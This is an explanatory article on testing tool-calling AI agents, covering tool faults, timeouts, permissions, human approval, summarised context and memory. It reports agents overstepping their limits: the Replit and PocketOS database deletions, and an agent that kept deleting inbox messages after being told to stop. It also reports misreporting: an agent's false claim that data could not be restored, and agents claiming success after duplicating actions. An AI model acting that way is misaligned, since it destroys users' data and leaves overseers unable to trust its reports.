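Fault injection means deliberately making a tool fail during a test. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that sits between an agent and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a common standard for giving agents access to tools. The program can return an error, or it can delay, withhold or change a tool's answer. The researchers tested two open-weight models in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

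The agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework, so a test that counted only finished runs would have missed most of the damage. Some agents did not use the tools at all. One calculated unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. A good answer from such a run doesn't show that the agent can cope with a broken tool.

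The 60% drop is not a forecast for production. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussions in the public code repositories of MCP tools, and people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears after a minute. About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, meaning they continue until someone fixes them. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred in the experiment were temporary, so the study is a useful stress test but provides little evidence about occasional timeouts.

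The mix of injected faults varies widely between studies. Delays and missing replies make up about 10% of Iannillo and colleagues' mix, while in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), timeouts alone account for 30% and rate limits for another 20%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) classifies faults by whether a retry can succeed, as it can after a brief rate limit but not after the provider suspends the account. An agent that always retries would look reliable in a test that included only faults where a retry can succeed. A company that has production logs should therefore take its mix of faults from them.

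### When the agent cannot tell what happened

A timeout is harder to handle than an ordinary error because the agent can't tell whether the action took effect. If a refund request times out, the payment service may never have received it, may have paid the customer but failed to deliver the confirmation, or may still be processing the payment.

Li simulated six services, including billing, email and support tickets, in an environment that can produce each of these cases. The agent sees the same timeout in every case, and a ledger records every action that took effect. Nine recent models completed 25,930 runs across all the experiments. The six strongest models almost always checked what had happened before trying again. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, they duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. But when the request was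 still in progress, the six strongest models duplicated it in 56% of runs.

The agents checked for the action and found nothing, so they sent the request again, and then the original went through as well. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can avoid this in every case. If one request never ran and another will run after a very long delay, every check gives the same result for both until the delay ends. To complete the task in the first case, the agent must eventually send the request again. Because it can't distinguish the two cases, it will also do so in the second, and the action will happen twice.

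Waiting helps if the service has a known maximum delay. In one of Li's experiments, simulated requests took 90 seconds to go through, and waiting 120 seconds before checking raised exactly-once success to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, exactly-once success was only 84% with an hour allowed, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it sends the request again. The service carries out requests with the same key at most once. Across the faults Li tested, offering keys on every write cut the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. A mock that ignores keys would hide one of the most important differences between safe and unsafe payment services.

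*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes other properties that determine whether an agent can recover. They include how long a key remains valid, whether a status query can miss recent actions, how late an accepted request can still take effect and whether a later action can reverse it. The invented retailer would need to establish each of these for its payment service and build them into the mock.

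The hidden outcome in the test also affects the score. If the retailer's mock always times out before making the payment, an agent that blindly retries would get every ticket right, but in production it would sometimes pay twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) avoids this by scoring each decision against all the hidden outcomes that fit what the agent saw. It counts a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it or there is proof that the original request ended without taking effect.

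Liu and colleagues also found that a small change in wording can alter what an agent does next. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and displayed a second, invalid one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The experiment covered only four kinds of software task, but it gives testers good reason to copy tool descriptions and messages from production word for word.

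The harness made almost no difference to duplicate actions in Li's study, while AlphaEval found an 11-point gap. But Li gave every harness the same simulated tools and counted repeated actions, whereas AlphaEval compared products with their own defaults on long professional tasks. A harness can therefore affect the quality of a report without affecting whether an agent pays someone twice.

Li's agents reported that they had completed the task in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated an action. The invented retailer would have to count the payments to discover double refunds, rather than rely on the agent's closing messages.

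### How many refund tickets meet a timeout

In the invented example, 2% of payment calls time out and each ticket needs three calls. If the timeouts are independent, the chance that all three calls succeed is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1%. The rest of the tickets meet at least one timeout:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%, and 3,000 tickets × 5.88% ≈ 176 tickets a day

This is slightly below the 180 timeouts a day because a few tickets have more than one. The original test included no timeouts, so its result is evidence only about the roughly 2,824 tickets without one.

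Longer tasks are more likely to hit a timeout. If 2% of calls time out, a task with ten calls has an 18% chance of at least one timeout, and a task with fifty has a 64% chance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) makes the same point about its own fault tests, which apply a fault rate to each step.

Real timeouts often come in clusters, because one overloaded server can affect many calls. The same 2% rate would affect only 60 tickets a day if all three calls on a ticket always timed out together, and 180 if no ticket had more than one timeout. An outage could also concentrate a month's timeouts in one afternoon. The retailer would have to check its payment logs to see which pattern applies.

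Adding timeouts to the mock at the production rate would affect only about 24 of the 400 test tickets, which is too few to measure how often the agent pays twice. The retailer would learn more by forcing a timeout on the refund call in every ticket and varying whether the payment had gone through, had failed or was still in progress. It could then multiply each case's error rate by how often that case occurs in production.

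Suppose only one of the three calls pays the refund, and the other two look up information. About 60 refunds a day would then time out, and the agent would see the same timeout message whether a refund had gone through or was still in progress. If all 60 had gone through and only the confirmations were missing, the 0.5% rate for the strongest models in Li's simulation would mean about one double refund every three days. If all 60 were still in progress, the 56% rate would mean about 34 a day, more than the 30 wrong refunds a day that the retailer expected from its original test. These figures are only illustrations, because Li's services are not the retailer's.

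## What the agent was permitted to do

The hypothetical refund agent can pay a customer twice only because its credentials let it send payments. People often call its refund limit ($50 in the test, $500 in production) a "permission", a word they use for four different things.

| Kind of permission | What it covers | How it might differ for the invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the prompt says the agent may do | The test prompt states the refund limit; the production prompt leaves it out |
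| Written policy | What the company's documents allow | The company changes its refund rules after the test |
| Credential | What the payment service will accept from the agent | The test key works for refunds up to $50; the production key works up to $500 |
| Human approval | What a person must agree to first | A script approves every test request; a busy employee reviews production requests |

The four can also conflict within one environment. If the production prompt set a limit of $500 but the payment key had no limit, the agent could refund a $2,000 order if it misread its prompt. A test report that gave the limit as $500 would describe only the prompt.

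### Why the credential matters more than the policy

An instruction restricts an agent only as long as the model follows it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A written policy restricts an agent even less directly, because the agent may never read it. The policy has an effect only once someone turns it into an instruction, an approval rule or a restriction on a credential.

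A credential is a key, token or password that a service checks before it carries out a request. If the payment service rejects refunds above $500, the agent cannot issue a larger one, regardless of its prompt. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this protection should hold as agents become more capable, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons.

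An agent's actual permissions depend on its effective credential, meaning what the service will accept, rather than on what anyone intended. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a read-only policy whose deployed credential can also write. They want institutions to record the conflict and then test where the boundary is. The invented retailer could do this by requesting a $501 refund on a dummy order and confirming that the payment service rejects it.

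Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program should have only the access that the job requires, but excess access is common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Unused access may do little harm in a script that runs the same steps every time, but an agent chooses its own steps and, according to the same paper, often picks an over-privileged tool when a more limited one would do.

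Withholding a credential also works only if the agent can't find another one. In April 2026, a coding agent was working on a staging task for PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. The agent reportedly deleted the company's production database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF, said the agent had found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data.

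Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway recovered the data, and API deletions now have the same 48-hour undo period as dashboard deletions. If PocketOS had first tested the agent in a sandbox without that token, the test would not have warned of the deletion. To know an agent's effective authority, a tester therefore has to look for every credential the agent can reach, including those nobody meant to give it.

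Two environments can also give an agent the same tools but different authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several things a company can restrict: the tools an agent sees, whether it may use one at a given step, the values it may supply, the data it gets back and the authority it may pass to a sub-agent. The invented retailer's agent has the same refund tool in test and production, and only the permitted amount differs, so comparing tool lists would not reveal the difference.

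### Tests with too little or too much access

A read-only test shows how an agent gathers information and what it proposes to do, but not how it handles write access. Suppose the invented retailer gave its agent read-only access and asked staff to check 400 proposed refunds. Good proposals would be evidence of good judgment, but the agent would have had no chance to send a payment to the wrong order or send it twice.

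Tight restrictions can also cause behaviour that would not occur in production. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another route when denied permission. In a read-only test, an agent might waste effort on workarounds it would not need if it had a working payment key.

Conversely, testing an agent with broader rights than it has in production can overstate the harm it would do. An agent with an administrator's key might delete a customer's account while trying to clear a failed refund, an action production would block if the agent's key there cannot delete accounts. The failure is still worth recording because it is a reason not to widen the agent's access later. Such a test also leaves out refusals, so the retailer would not learn whether the agent asks for help when the payment service rejects a refund,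 or wrongly tells the customer that the money is on its way.

Some mistakes remain possible even when test and production credentials match exactly. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were given but did more than they were asked. The invented agent could respect its $500 limit and still refund an item that the customer wanted to keep. A grader therefore has to compare the agent's actions with the task as well as with its limits.

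### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's production database, which, according to SaaStr, held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning that the agent should make no further changes, and SaaStr says he warned it eleven times in capital letters.

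The agent was doing development work with production permissions. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production, and SaaStr says it had never imagined that they shared one. The agent's database credential allowed the deletion even though its instructions prohibited it.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it. Lemkin has also said that the app was a demonstration, although the data was real, and that he lost about 100 hours of work.

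Much of this account comes from the affected customer, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that the agent had deleted production data while in development. He wrote that this "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and said that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Replit also announced improvements to its rollback system and a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

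SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze. Separating the development and production databases gives stronger protection because it limits what the agent can reach. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses the production one. Under this arrangement, an agent that ignored a freeze would damage development data.

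Similar mistakes happen without AI agents. IT Brew's *When a test platform fails* describes a major retailer that connected its test platform for customer accounts to production databases, so changes in one carried over to the other. A label such as "development" or "test" is therefore weak evidence of an agent's authority unless someone has checked which database its credential opens.

### Approval as part of the environment

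Companies often require a person to approve an agent's more serious actions, but the timing varies between products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys these approval systems and reports that users must approve every action in Claude Code's default mode, while users of Devin, another coding agent, approve a plan and later the finished code. If a test and production use different arrangements, the reviewer will have different chances to catch a mistake in each.

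A test may also replace the usual reviewer with a script or an engineer. A script that approves everything lets through errors that a person would have stopped, so the test may make the deployment look worse than it is. An engineer who knows that the test is about wrong refunds will probably catch more of them than an employee halfway through a shift, which makes the deployment look better than it is.

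*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses a simulated reviewer to compare rules for when an agent should ask permission. It assumes that each prompt in a ten-task session makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one. The ranking of the rules changes with the assumed strength of this effect. The paper presents the result as a check on how much the assumption matters, which is fair, since nobody measured the fatigue of real reviewers.

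In Yan's study, 34 people without a software background decided whether to approve each of 18 actions by a scripted assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants approved these actions 40.3% of the time. The approval rate ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

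The session took about 11 minutes, so these reviewers had little time to grow tired. They had nothing real at stake, though, and might have been more careful with their own money. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a fresh reviewer will stop most unwanted actions.

Another 35 participants set rules in advance and saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope requests that reached them. Yan cautions against a direct comparison because these participants' own rules determined which requests they saw. But the figures don't support the idea that fewer prompts alone make people review more carefully.

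Participants who had to decide on every action spent about 142 seconds deciding, or roughly 8 seconds per decision. If each ticket of the invented retailer needed one approval, a reviewer working at that speed would finish the 400 test tickets in about 53 minutes. The 3,000 tickets that arrive in a day would take more than six and a half hours without a break. A test with a single reviewer could easily end before the workload began to affect that person's judgment.

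*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides some evidence of this problem in real use. It examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. Some reports belong to both groups. The study covers only incidents, so it can't show how often approval prevents one.

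Approval requirements can also stop applying when an agent works through an employee's account. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in an outage of a tool that shows cloud customers their costs. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, reports that Kiro normally needed two people to approve a change but had received an engineer's permissions and could proceed without approval. Amazon disputes that the agent's autonomy was to blame and told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Under either explanation, testing the approval rule with an ordinary account would have been a poor guide to what Kiro could do with the engineer's account. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

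### Checking whether reviewers really review

Hsu and colleagues argue that careless approval makes an agent more autonomous than its settings suggest. On their five-tier scale of autonomy, a person approves every material action at T2, while at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. They classify a deployment as T3 if the approval log shows that reviewers accept everything by reflex, even if the software requires approval at every step.

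One suggestion is to measure how long reviewers take to approve the agent's proposals and how often they edit or reject them. But a low rejection rate could mean either careful or careless review, because if the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject only one in a hundred. Quick approvals may also be reasonable when the refund is small and the facts are simple.

A planted-error test gives more direct evidence. The company occasionally inserts a proposal that is materially wrong, such as a refund for the wrong order, and the system blocks the planted action before it can take effect. Because the company knows which proposals are wrong, it can calculate how often reviewers catch them.

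A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. Planting many more errors would narrow that range, but reviewers who keep finding errors may become more watchful than usual. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the indicators still need calibration and that staff need protection from being punished over the results. They also leave open whether such tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work.

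The difference between reviewers could matter more to the invented retailer than a modest improvement in the model. Suppose its agent proposes 30 wrong refunds a day. A test reviewer who catches 90% would let 3 through, while production reviewers who catch 60% would miss 12. Hsu and colleagues therefore consider approval logs from the deployment essential, even when an independent assessor tests everything else. Before launch, the retailer's closest substitute for those logs would be a pilot in which its ordinary reviewers handle a normal day's workload.

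### What a higher refund limit could cost

The original refund test had no reviewer. The most that the expected 30 wrong refunds a day could cost depends on the limit:

30 × $50 = $1,500 a day under the test limit

30 × $500 = $15,000 a day under the production limit

The possible loss grows tenfold without any change in the agent's accuracy. The actual loss would probably be lower, since few wrong refunds would reach the limit. If 3 of the 30 were for $500 and the other 27 were for $50, the total would be $2,850.

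The $15,000 maximum holds only if the payment service enforces the $500 limit and the agent pays each wrong refund once. If the limit appeared only in the prompt, a single mistake on an expensive order could cost more than $500. A double refund after a timeout could also push the total above $15,000.

The 1% rate may not hold for larger refunds. The test key could not issue refunds above $50, so the test contains no completed refunds between $50 and $500. Refunds in that range might involve more complicated orders or attract more false claims. The retailer could safely test this by raising the limit on its mock payment service to $500 and adding tickets for expensive orders, because the mock never moves money.

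## Memory and work queues

The estimate of 30 wrong refunds a day assumes that every ticket is a separate task, as it was in the test that produced the estimate. In production, the fictional retailer's agent will have notes from the previous 90 days, and six workers, each running a copy of the agent, will share a queue that changes while they work.

Most agent tests likewise start each task from a clean state, which keeps the trials independent but leaves out anything that builds up over many tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to reproduce a system's memory and session state, including past interactions that may influence its behavior.

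### Three kinds of memory

| Kind of memory | What it contains | When the agent loses it | Example from the invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one task | Instructions, messages, tool results and sometimes the model's earlier reasoning | At the end of the task, or sooner if the harness cuts old material | The ticket, the order and the result of the first payment call |
| Summary | A shortened version of a context that grew too long | At the end of the task; omitted details disappear as soon as the summary replaces the original | "Customer wants a refund for two of five items" |
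| Persistent store | Notes, rules or records from earlier tasks | When someone deletes them or they expire | Customer notes kept for 90 days |

The harness manages most of an agent's memory and work queue. Zhu and colleagues point out that it determines how the agent's history is presented to the model, what happens when that history gets too long and whether anything carries over to the next task. A model that succeeds in one harness may fail in another that has cut a key observation.

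### Context management and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that an agent has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's reasoning from earlier requests and replaces long conversations with a summary, a process called compaction.

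The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings: the 62.7% is at maximum effort and the 99.9% at high effort. Matching the settings gives a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
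| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With OpenAI's context management, Astra did better at no reasoning effort than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. It was also cheaper, at $17,332 instead of $26,098 for the maximum-effort runs.

An earlier experiment by OpenAI suggests why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

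When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. The score measures how efficiently the model plays compared with people, not the share of games it finishes. OpenAI reports only the combined gain, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a large effect too.

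Which harness is more faithful depends on the deployment. OpenAI says that it trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries of long conversations, and that ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. The Provider Adapter result is therefore a better guide to those products. A company whose harness discards earlier reasoning can expect a result closer to the Standard one. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparison between providers, and it now publishes both scores.

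Readers can easily confuse scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

### Summaries that lose the rules

Compaction also happens in tasks of ordinary length. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems often summarize well before the context is full, because models can become less reliable as it grows.

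Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested what these summaries leave out. They ran several models in one harness on long research and programming tasks, and varied when and how the harness summarized. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds an existing program but may not copy the original, submit anything derived from it, or use the internet. These rules appear only in the first message, so after compaction the agent can see them only if the summary repeats them.

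On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, despite the harness's instruction to preserve the user's constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Yet the scores of the two models with the largest context windows barely changed when the harness summarized more often. Salle and colleagues argue that benchmark scores don't reflect what summaries lose because the goal is fixed and the agent's work stays in files it can read again. A file of half-finished code shows what the agent is building, but not that the agent must stay off the internet. The cheating that the researchers saw on ProgramBench began before the first summary, so the missing rules did not start it.

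They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The overall loss was 19% when a language model judged which instructions had survived, and 24.5% with a different judge. They did not measure whether the sessions turned out worse as a result.

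*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found a similar decline with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Summaries kept 53% of safety rules after one round and 10% by the fifth, despite a prompt to keep them. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared agents at the same decision point with a summary, a truncated history or the full history, sampling 24 possible next actions from each. Recent events that should have changed the agent's course had a weaker or distorted effect when they appeared in a summary.

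A description of a deployment should therefore include the summary settings. In Salle and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on a research-replication benchmark when the harness summarized at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when it summarized at 260,000 or more. Having a smaller model write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to Opus 4.6's.

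Compaction probably poses little risk to the invented retailer on ordinary tickets, which are short. The risk is greater when a dispute runs for weeks in one conversation. If the customer says early on that they want a replacement for one item and a refund for another, a summary might keep "refund requested" and lose the replacement request. To test this, the retailer would need some conversations that are long enough to trigger several summaries and in which the customer states the replacement request only once.

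### Fresh and accumulated memory

A persistent store often helps an agent improve with experience. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared several memory designs with a plain agent, using three open-weight models and three benchmarks covering household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Storing records of past attempts raised the success rate on new tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. With Gemma-4-31B, success on the household tasks rose from 72.7% to 96.0%.

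Other designs sometimes did much worse than no memory. ExpeL, which stores lessons that the model draws from its attempts, reduced Llama-4-Scout's success on the same household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%. With the other two models, it raised success to 88% or more. A good result with one model is therefore weak evidence that a memory design will work with another.

The length of the test also matters. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps of visual puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it and ended at 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%. GLM 5.2 rose from 22% to 44% and then fell back to 22%. Claude Sonnet 5 also declined from its peak but ended at 48%, above the 40% it scored without memory.

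Performance also declined when the source material was correct. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 33 puzzles and had it repeatedly rewrite its lessons from them. Its average success rate on the same puzzles was 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten. Without memory, it had scored 58.5%. That baseline may be inflated because the researchers chose puzzles the model could already solve, but this doesn't explain the drop between the first and tenth rounds. Keeping raw records of past work was often as good as turning them into lessons, which suggests that the repeated rewriting caused much of the decline.

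Accumulated memory can also improve an agent's performance. *MemGuard* (2026) describes runs in which one store grew across a whole sequence of tasks without a reset, and agents with memory gradually overtook agents without it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports an average gain of 10.7 points for its own memory system. A helpful store can still cause new failures. In an analysis of tasks that the agent reliably solved without memory but failed with it, 52% of the failures came from following a stored item, most often a wrong one.

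A test with an empty store could therefore make the invented refund agent look better or worse than it will be in production. Keeping the memory for a week of testing might measure the agent's performance near its peak and miss a later decline. Test tasks must also give the agent reason to use what it stored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, describes research in which the harm did not show up in ordinary test sequences and appeared only when researchers controlled which experience later tasks reused. The retailer's 400 tickets would reveal little about customer notes if each came from a different customer.

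### Outdated notes and other users' notes

An agent with a large memory store usually sees only the few items that the harness retrieves for the current task. Retrieval typically looks for similar text, so it is poor at distinguishing an old fact from its replacement. In an example from *StaleBench* (2026), a cyclist has changed teams, and the stored statements about his old and new teams match the question "which team does he ride for now?" about equally well. Across a set of real facts that had changed, retrieval returned the outdated version 53% of the time.

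The agent may still recover if it can also see the current fact. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models a calendar entry with the right meeting room and an old note with the wrong one. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored a plain outdated note but always followed one made to look newer and more convincing.

When the note was dated just one day later than the calendar entry, errors rose sharply among the larger models, even though they could read the dates correctly. A harness that rewrites old notes and gives them today's date could cause the same errors. The experiment used fixed text instead of live tools, and its models are far smaller than leading commercial ones, so the exact error rates may not carry over. All four models were close to perfect accuracy when the conflict was resolved before they were shown anything.

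*STALE* (2026), a benchmark with 400 scenarios, found that models could identify an outdated memory and still fail to act on the update. They were especially prone to error when a user's question assumed the old fact. For example, a customer of the invented retailer might ask "When will my approved refund arrive?" after a supervisor had withdrawn the approval.

A note can also be correct for one person and wrong for another. In *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one user asks a hospital-database agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores that meaning. Another user who asks the same question but means the calendar year then gets the wrong count with no warning.

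Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with shared memory on two hospital databases and with a shared conversation history in a workplace chat. Harmless instructions from one user changed the output for later users in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers designed the instructions to cause trouble and paired them with related tasks, so these rates don't estimate how often the problem occurs in real use. A privacy check alone would miss some of these failures, because a shared note can contain no personal data and still lead to a wrong answer. A filter that removed user-specific instructions before storage cut the rate from 57% to 6% in the workplace chat, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases.

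### How 270 false notes build up

Suppose one in every 1,000 tickets leaves a false note in the invented agent's store, such as a record that a customer has returned an item they still have:

3,000 tickets a day ÷ 1,000 = 3 false notes a day

3 false notes a day × 90 days = 270 false notes in the store

The total levels off at 270 because, after 90 days, old notes expire as fast as new ones arrive. The original test could not have revealed this buildup. Even if the retailer had kept the memory between tickets, 400 tickets would have produced only 0.4 false notes on average, and probably none in a single test.

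The harm depends on how often the agent retrieves these notes. If each note applies to one customer, and one in ten of those customers writes again before the note expires, the agent would retrieve a false note for about one ticket every three days. A false general rule, such as "damaged items don't need a photo", could do far more harm because it could affect every damage claim for 90 days.

Expiry may not remove the error. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which a false rule influences the agent's work, and the record of that work leads the agent to write the same rule again. Deleting the first version leaves the record and any later versions in place. Their evidence is a statistical association between earlier and later rules, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. If this cycle occurs in the retailer's system, each rewritten note would start a new 90-day period, and the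 total could exceed 270 days.

The retailer can test this without waiting three months. It could build a memory store that resembles 90 days of notes and run the same tickets with that store and with an empty one to see whether memory helps overall. It could then plant false notes in a copy of the full store and rerun the tickets to see how many refunds the false notes change. Each ticket should start from a saved copy of the store, or the notes from one trial will affect the next.

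### Which tickets arrive, and in what order

Testers choose the tasks in a test set, so its mix of cases differs from that of a production queue, which contains whatever arrives. This affects even an agent with no memory. If one ticket in 1,000 involves a refund to a closed bank account, the invented retailer will receive three a day, but a random sample of 400 tickets has a 67% chance of containing none. Testers can add rare cases on purpose, as long as they reweight the overall error rate before using it as a forecast.

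Base rates, meaning how common each kind of case is, can also change how often an agent's decisions are right. Suppose the refund agent refuses 90% of false claims and 2% of honest ones. In a test with 200 of each, it would refuse 180 false claims and 4 honest ones, so 98% of its refusals would be right. If only 1% of production tickets were false, it would refuse 27 false claims and about 59 honest ones each day. More than two-thirds of its refusals would then be wrong, even though its error rate for each kind of claim was the same as in the test.

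When memory persists between tickets, their order affects what the agent learns. Zhang and colleagues found that updating a memory store batch by batch produced worse results than processing the same experience all at once. Mixing different kinds of tasks in a batch sped up the decline, while a run of near-identical tasks led to lessons too narrow for other cases. If the retailer sorted its test tickets by type, the agent might build a better memory in testing than it would from a normal day's mixture.

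A slow agent does no harm in a test that runs one ticket at a time, but it can create a backlog in production. To keep up with 3,000 tickets a day, six workers running around the clock must each finish one every 2.9 minutes. If they averaged 3 minutes, they would finish 2,880 a day in total, and the backlog would grow by 120 tickets a day. After ten days, a new ticket would wait about ten hours. By then, the customer may have written again, sent the item back or gotten a refund by phone.

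Priority rules determine which customers face that delay. If the retailer always handles expensive orders first, customers with small claims may wait for days while the average waiting time still looks acceptable. The agent's most out-of-date tickets would also come from these customers, and a test with only fresh tickets would not show how well the agent handles them.

### Changes while the agent is working

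In many benchmarks, the agent observes, acts and observes again, and nothing else changes in the environment while the model thinks. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), this is true of OSWorld, WebArena and several other tests in which agents operate computers, phones or websites.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark where events continue while the agent works. The benchmark simulates a phone with twelve apps, and the time a model spends generating an answer advances the simulated clock. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who is ordering a cab and must order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes. Other scenarios add failing tools or irrelevant events such as spam.

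GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score on Gaia2, 42%, but failed on time-sensitive tasks. The models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. Testers still have reason to measure speed and accuracy together, because a higher effort setting can improve an answer but make it too late. Gaia2 also stops the clock during provider outages and rate limits, which makes it more lenient than a customer's deadline.

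*One Step, Four Clocks* separates three failures that a single success rate would combine. An agent can miss a change, decide using outdated information, or make the right decision but act too late. For example, a customer of the invented retailer might withdraw a refund request while the agent is handling it. If the agent never sees the withdrawal, the harness needs to deliver new messages during the task. If it sees the message but pays anyway, the problem is its decision. If the withdrawal arrives after the agent has sent the payment, only a way to stop or reverse it would help.

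Employees can change records too. An agent might read an order that hasn't been refunded, spend a minute checking the policy, and then send a refund that a colleague has issued by phone in the meantime. The payment service can prevent this by rejecting any refund based on an order record that has changed since the agent read it. A test where nobody else changes the records can't show whether that protection works.

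Cancelling a task may leave a tool call running after the harness has stopped the agent, and may leave shared software in a bad state. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a 2023 incident in which a cancelled request left data in a shared connection and ChatGPT then showed that data to another user.

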